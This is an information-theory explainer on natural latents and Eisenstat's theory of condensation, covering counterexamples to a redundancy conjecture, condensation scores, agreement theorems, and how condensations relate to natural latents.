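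Let X be a list of n coins and Y the list of their noisy copies, with each coin-copy pair independent of the others. Each coin Xⱼ is a redund with an error of h(p), the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with probability p. At p = 0.1, that is 0.469 bits. (The comment's formula for the mutual information omits the leading 1 in 1 − h(p), but this doesn't affect the argument.) A variable that copies all n coins contains all these redunds, but its error is 0.469n bits, which exceeds any fixed limit when n is large enough.

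The sketch left open whether a cleverer choice of Ω could keep most of the shared information while discarding most of the rest. The commenter thought this was obviously impossible but hadn't proved it, and posted an unchecked proof attempt by OpenAI's o3.

The following argument fills the gap. Suppose Ω leaves at most f < 1 bits of uncertainty about each Xⱼ. Applying the chain rule one coin at a time shows that Ω's two redundancy errors add up to at least a sum of n terms. Each term is the total redundancy error of some latent over a single coin and its noisy copy, where the latent also leaves at most f bits of uncertainty about the original coin. Such a latent can't have zero redundancy error, because it would then be independent of both coins and leave a full bit of uncertainty. So each term is at least some positive δ that depends on p and f but not on n, and Ω's errors add up to at least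 nδ.

The argument requires a small p. With p = 0.1 and a multiple of 3, Ω could lose 1.4 bits about each redund, which is more than a coin contains. With p = 0.01, Ω could lose at most 0.24 bits, and the argument applies. Because p can be arbitrarily small, the example rules out fixed multiples of ε and any other bound that goes to zero with ε and holds for variables of every size.

In 2026 Grisha Pochuev posted a different counterexample in the same thread. X is a string of n random bits, and Y is an exact copy of X, except that with probability ε it is blank. Each bit of X is a redund with an error of exactly ε. A maximal redund Ω has to contain nearly all the bits. It also can't depend much on whether Y is blank, because X gives no information about that. So Ω must still contain most of the string when Y is blank, and X then gives about n bits of information about Ω that Y doesn't. The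 resulting error is of order nε, so no fixed multiple of ε can bound it for all n. Pochuev's argument doesn't use the requirement that Ω be nearly deterministic, so the conjecture would fail even without that requirement.

With n = 100 and ε = 0.001, a copy of X has a redundancy error of 0.1 bits, or 100 times ε. A copy of Y has an error of only 0.011 bits, which arises only because X doesn't show whether the string went missing. That is still 11 times ε, and the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks, but the error itself goes to zero, whatever the length of the string. Pochuev's example therefore doesn't rule out a bound somewhat weaker than a fixed multiple of ε, but the noisy copies do.

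Wentworth and Lorell had said they might pay part of the bounty for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out any similar theorem. Pochuev asked them for a verdict, and the thread contains no answer. The failure of the conjecture doesn't affect the Lean theorem.

The earlier commenter had suggested letting the permitted error grow with the amount of shared information, or judging a redund by the fraction of its entropy that is shared. Either change would accommodate both counterexamples. When p = 0.1, a copy of all n noisy coins is 53% shared information, the same as a copy of one coin, and in Pochuev's example the shared fraction is the same for the whole string as for any single bit. The commenter didn't prove a theorem for either version, and also suggested restricting the conjecture to variables with a roughly hierarchical structure, hoping that physical systems usually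 have one.

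## Condensation, with many latent variables instead of one

A natural latent has to account for everything the observables share, so one may not exist when different groups of observables share different things. Let P, Q and R be independent fair coins, and let X₁ = (P, Q), X₂ = (P, R) and X₃ = (Q, R). Each pair of observables shares one coin, but no coin is common to all three. A latent that explains all the dependence has to contain all three coins, but each observable contains only two, so no exact natural latent exists even in this simple case.

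Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which he presented in a 2025 paper, gives each subset of the observables its own latent. In this example, the latent for {X₁, X₂} is P, the latent for {X₁, X₃} is Q, the latent for {X₂, X₃} is R, and the other four are constants. Much like the theory of natural latents, condensation aims to find conditions under which two people who model the same data separately will end up with matching concepts.

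### How the score works

Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) compares the latents to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook is tagged with one or more questions. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so if each subject's notebook explains them separately, the clerk fetches the same explanation twice for a visitor who asks about both. Putting the explanation in a third notebook tagged with both questions avoids this.

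In the probabilistic version, a notebook is a latent, its tags are the observables it contributes to, and entropy takes the place of length. Each observable must be a function of the latents that contribute to it. Write Λ_A for the latent of subset A, and U_A for the latents of all larger subsets that contain A. The conditioned score for a set S of observables is then

score(S) = the sum of H(Λ_A|U_A) over every A that overlaps S.

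The clerk always fetches the more general notebooks along with the more specific ones, so the specific ones need not be readable without them. That is why the score conditions on U_A. Eisenstat also defines a simple score, which uses H(Λ_A) and so requires each notebook to be readable by itself.

The conditioned score is never lower than H(X_S), the joint entropy of the observables in S. The latents fetched for S, together called F, determine X_S, so H(X_S) ≤ H(F). If we add these latents one at a time, starting with those for the largest subsets, each adds at most H(Λ_A|U_A) to the joint entropy, because the latents in U_A have already been added. Hence H(F) ≤ score(S). The score's excess over H(X_S) is therefore the sum of H(F|X_S), the fetched information that the observables in S don't determine, and score(S) − H(F), which measures dependence between latents that the latents for larger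 subsets don't account for.

In the example with three coins, answering a question about X₁ takes two bits and answering a question about any two observables takes three, the minimum in both cases. A commenter on Demski's review objected that having one notebook per question is always perfect. That is true for visitors with a single question, but someone who asked about X₁ and X₂ would then have to read four bits, though the two observables have a joint entropy of three.

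The theory therefore depends on visitors asking several questions at once, an assumption Demski finds artificial. If they asked one at a time and there were no penalty for storage, the best policy would be to compress each answer separately, and no shared concepts would emerge. He suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval. Condensation also ignores the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks, which limits it as a model of thought.

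Jeremy Gillen and Daniel C worked through a less trivial example with 36 points in the plane. The points form four clusters in two groups. Clusters in the same group have centres close together, and all four have roughly the same shape. Modelling the points in sequence, with each predicted from all the earlier ones, gives a perfect score for the first point and for all 36 together, but answering a question about the last point alone requires looking up all the earlier ones. A model with separate latents for the group centres, the cluster centres and the common shape scores much better on most subsets. Its score still isn't perfect, because a single point doesn't determine the exact centre of its cluster.

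The notebook picture also applies to particular strings of data, with the length of the text in place of entropy, but this version works poorly for pieces of information smaller than one bit. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* gives the example of a random string in which 70% of the bits are ones. The ideal arrangement would have one notebook recording the 70% and a short notebook for each bit. A thousand such bits contain about 881 bits of information, but a notebook can't be shorter than one bit, so the short notebooks alone take up 1000 bits. Grouping the bits allows compression, but answering a question about one bit then requires fetching its whole group.

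Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) suggests counting a symbol with probability q as −log₂ q bits. Recording a predictable coin flip by itself would then take less than one bit on average. Eisenstat may have a similar unpublished solution, in which the latent for the full set supplies a probability distribution for scoring the other latents.

### When two condensations agree

A condensation is perfect if its score equals the joint entropy for every S, which means both parts of the excess are zero. Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect exactly when two conditions hold. First, each observable that a latent contributes to must determine that latent on its own. Second, the latents must form a hierarchy, in which Λ_A is independent, given U_A, of all other latents except those of subsets of A.

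Some data have no perfect condensation. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coins, and let X₃ indicate whether they match. Any two of the three variables are independent, so a latent that can be computed from either of two variables alone must be constant. Only the latents for single observables remain, and their score for all three is at least three bits, although the joint entropy is two bits. Demski traces the problem to negative interaction information, since X₁ and X₂ have no mutual information on their own but have one bit given X₃.

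If Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same data, then for any subset A, Alice's latents for A and for all larger sets containing A are together a function of Bob's corresponding latents, and vice versa. Their latents for A alone needn't match. Suppose X and Y share a coin C, and X also contains a private coin U. Alice may store U in the latent for X alone, while Bob stores whether U matches C. These two latents are statistically independent, but either one determines the other once C is known.

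Eisenstat's general theorem, which he calls the objectivity theorem, allows for imperfect condensations. One picks some of Alice's latents, T, and asks how well a chosen set of Bob's determines them. The step from Ebtekar's proof is enough to derive a bound of this kind. All of Bob's latents together determine the observables, so they leave at most H(T|X₁,…,Xₙ) bits of uncertainty about T. Now discard the latents outside the chosen set one at a time, taking those with smaller subsets first. Discarding Λ_B raises the uncertainty about T by at most

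I(Λ_B; X_out|K) + H(T|X_out),

where K is the set of latents Bob still has and X_out is the set of observables outside B. The first term is zero if Bob's latents obey the hierarchy. The second is small if one can work out T from observables to which Λ_B doesn't contribute.

This also proves the exact result. Let T be Alice's latents for A and the larger sets containing it, and suppose Bob discards every latent whose subset doesn't contain all of A. For each latent he discards, some observable in A lies outside its subset, and that observable alone determines T, so discarding the latent loses no information about T.

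In the approximate case, information about a concept can leak into the latents of neighbouring subsets, so the bound usually has to cover a somewhat larger set of Bob's latents than the one that corresponds exactly to Alice's. Like the theorem about mediators and redunds, the derivation makes different assumptions about the two people. It requires the hierarchy only for Bob's latents and recoverability from the observables only for Alice's.

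### Converting between condensations and natural latents

Gillen and Daniel C were the first to work out how the two theories, which have similar aims, are related mathematically. They did this in March 2026 as part of a residency run by the research organisations PIBBSS and Iliad. They start from a condensation whose score is within ε of the minimum for every S, and collect all the latents that contribute to at least two observables. Each remaining latent contributes to only one observable, and the mediation error of the collection is at most ε. If one observable is missing, every latent in the collection still contributes to at least one of the others, so the others determine the collection to within ε.

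The collection is therefore a weak natural latent, which only has to satisfy weak redundancy. In the example with three coins, the collection is (P, Q, R). Any two observables determine it exactly, but X₁ alone leaves R unknown, so strong redundancy fails by one bit. The same construction works within any subset of the observables, so a single condensation gives a family of weak natural latents.

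The candidate for a strong natural latent consists of only the latents that contribute to every observable in the chosen subset. Any one of these observables determines those latents to within ε. If the latents shared by some but not all of the observables add at most δ bits, the mediation error for k observables is at most ε + kδ. Strong natural latents therefore appear where almost no structure is shared by only some of the observables. In the three-coin example, all the structure is shared by only some of the observables, and δ is three bits.

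One can also build a condensation from a natural latent. Assign the natural latent Λ to the full set of observables, let the latent for each single observable be a copy of it, and make the rest constant. A little algebra then gives

score(S) − H(X_S) = (mediation error of Λ within S) + H(Λ|X_S).

If mediation and strong deterministic redundancy each hold to within ε, the excess is at most 2ε. With only two observables and a latent that is a function of them, the two errors are never added together, because the second term is zero when S contains both observables and the first is zero when S contains only one.

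The noisy copy with p = 0.1 illustrates this. The table gives the scores, in bits, for the two latents considered earlier.

| Observables in the question | Minimum | Shared latent is a copy of X | Shared latent is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y alone | 1 | 1.469 | 1 |
| X and Y | 1.469 | 1.469 | 2 |

If the shared latent is a copy of X, someone who asks only about Y has to read all of X and then the correction. The excess of 0.469 bits equals the redundancy error. If the latent is constant, someone who asks about both coins reads their common information twice, and the excess of 0.531 bits equals the mediation error.

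The match holds for deterministic natural latents. If we append an independent fair coin flip to Λ, stochastic redundancy is unaffected, but every score rises by one bit because the clerk fetches the flip each time. A stochastic natural latent therefore has to be made deterministic before it gives a good condensation. The Lean theorem guarantees that this is possible for two observables, though the excess could be as much as 96 times the total stochastic error.

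The exact agreement theorem for natural latents, in which any two over the same observables determine each other, is a special case of the theorem for perfect condensations. Putting each of the two natural latents into the construction above gives two perfect condensations. No subset is larger than the full set, so agreement at that level means that the two latents determine each other. The condensation theorem also applies to the three coins, where Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't because there is no exact strong natural latent. However, it doesn't guarantee a match between individual latents for smaller subsets, where one can translate a latent only together with those above it.

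Eisenstat told Demski that he finds Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat prefers to look for common ground between agents. According to *Condensation*, however, the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this preference, because it too specifies conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to translation. That seems right for perfect condensations. Eisenstat has since recommended Gillen and Daniel C's comparison as background reading. Wentworth and Lorell don't appear to have replied to it.

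### Looser conditions

Requiring any one observable to determine a latent is very strict. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat replaces this requirement with what he calls almost perfect condensation. There must not be too many latents, they must approximately obey the hierarchy, and any sufficiently large number of the observables a latent contributes to must nearly determine it. If the subsets also differ enough from each other, the latents of two such condensations should correspond one to one. Without that requirement, a small number of latents in one model still determine each latent in the other.

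Eisenstat's example uses a collection of dice with unknown biases. Each observable is the sum of rolls of two of the dice, and the latents include the bias of each die. It takes many sums involving the same die to learn much about its bias. For the example to work, each die has to appear in enough sums, and no two dice can appear in nearly the same sums. Eisenstat concedes that this is artificial and would like more natural examples.

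Realistic data often have structure at many scales, which makes the subsets hard to separate. In a picture of a tree, one latent might give the tree's position and rough shape, and another the details of a branch. For two models to agree about the tree, points outside the area of the branch have to be enough to recover the tree's overall shape. They are enough if the tree is far larger than the branch, but may not be if the two are closer in size.

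Two models of the same system may still constrain each other when their latents don't match one-to-one. One example is a random walk, in which a position moves up or down one step at a time. One can model it by recording the position at a middle time, then at a time within each half, and so on, with the recorded positions as the latents. Someone who divides the walk at different times gets different latents, and there is no reason to expect a one-to-one match between the two sets. But each latent in one model can be estimated fairly well from a few in the other. Eisenstat asks whether a similar relation holds for more complicated physical systems.

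### Information that many parts hold together

No single atom of a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog, so if the atoms are the observables, "dog" fails strong redundancy. It satisfies weak redundancy, but that only requires that one can identify the dog with any one atom missing. In fact, a head, a paw or a strand of DNA would be enough. Specifying how many atoms are needed doesn't help much, because a few neighbouring atoms that form a piece of DNA can be more informative than a far larger number scattered at random.

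One proposed remedy is to add variables for information that a group of parts reveals only jointly, and then look for redundancy among those variables too. But this counts some information twice. For two independent coins, the joint variable is whether they match, and listing it alongside the coins uses three bits to describe a two-bit system. A commenter on the proposal suggested ignoring joint information, as condensation does, and accepting less exact results. The proposal's author replied that joint information is too important a feature of the world to leave out.

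Daniel C suggested changing the definition of a redund instead. Under the new definition, a latent is a redund over a chosen collection of subsets of the observables if each subset in the collection nearly determines the latent. If the subsets are the single observables, this is strong redundancy, and if they are all the sets with one observable missing, it is weak redundancy. For the dog, the collection would consist of every set of atoms from which one could tell that it was a dog. The subsets can overlap, so a latent might be recoverable from X₁ and X₂ together, or from X₂ and X₃ together, but not from X₂ alone.

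These collections form what information theorists call the redundancy lattice, an ordering of the ways several sources can carry the same information. Daniel C would prefer latents that can be recovered from many small subsets, and would combine this with mediation to decide which natural latents are best. One could then add the latents found this way to the observables and search again, so that "head" and "paw" can serve as evidence for "dog". He also sees a use for the lattice when agents have partly overlapping observations, since it would show which latents each group of agents could recover.

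This is still a proposal and has no translation theorem of its own, but Eisenstat has a similar idea for condensation. His example is the shape of a coloured region in an image. Points close together give less information about the shape than the same number of points spread across the region, so he suggests replacing the minimum number of observables with a rule for which sets are informative enough. For example, a set could qualify if it comes within a certain distance of every point in the region. His reasoning about almost perfect condensations carries over to this version, but the result depends on the rule, and he has no general way to choose one.
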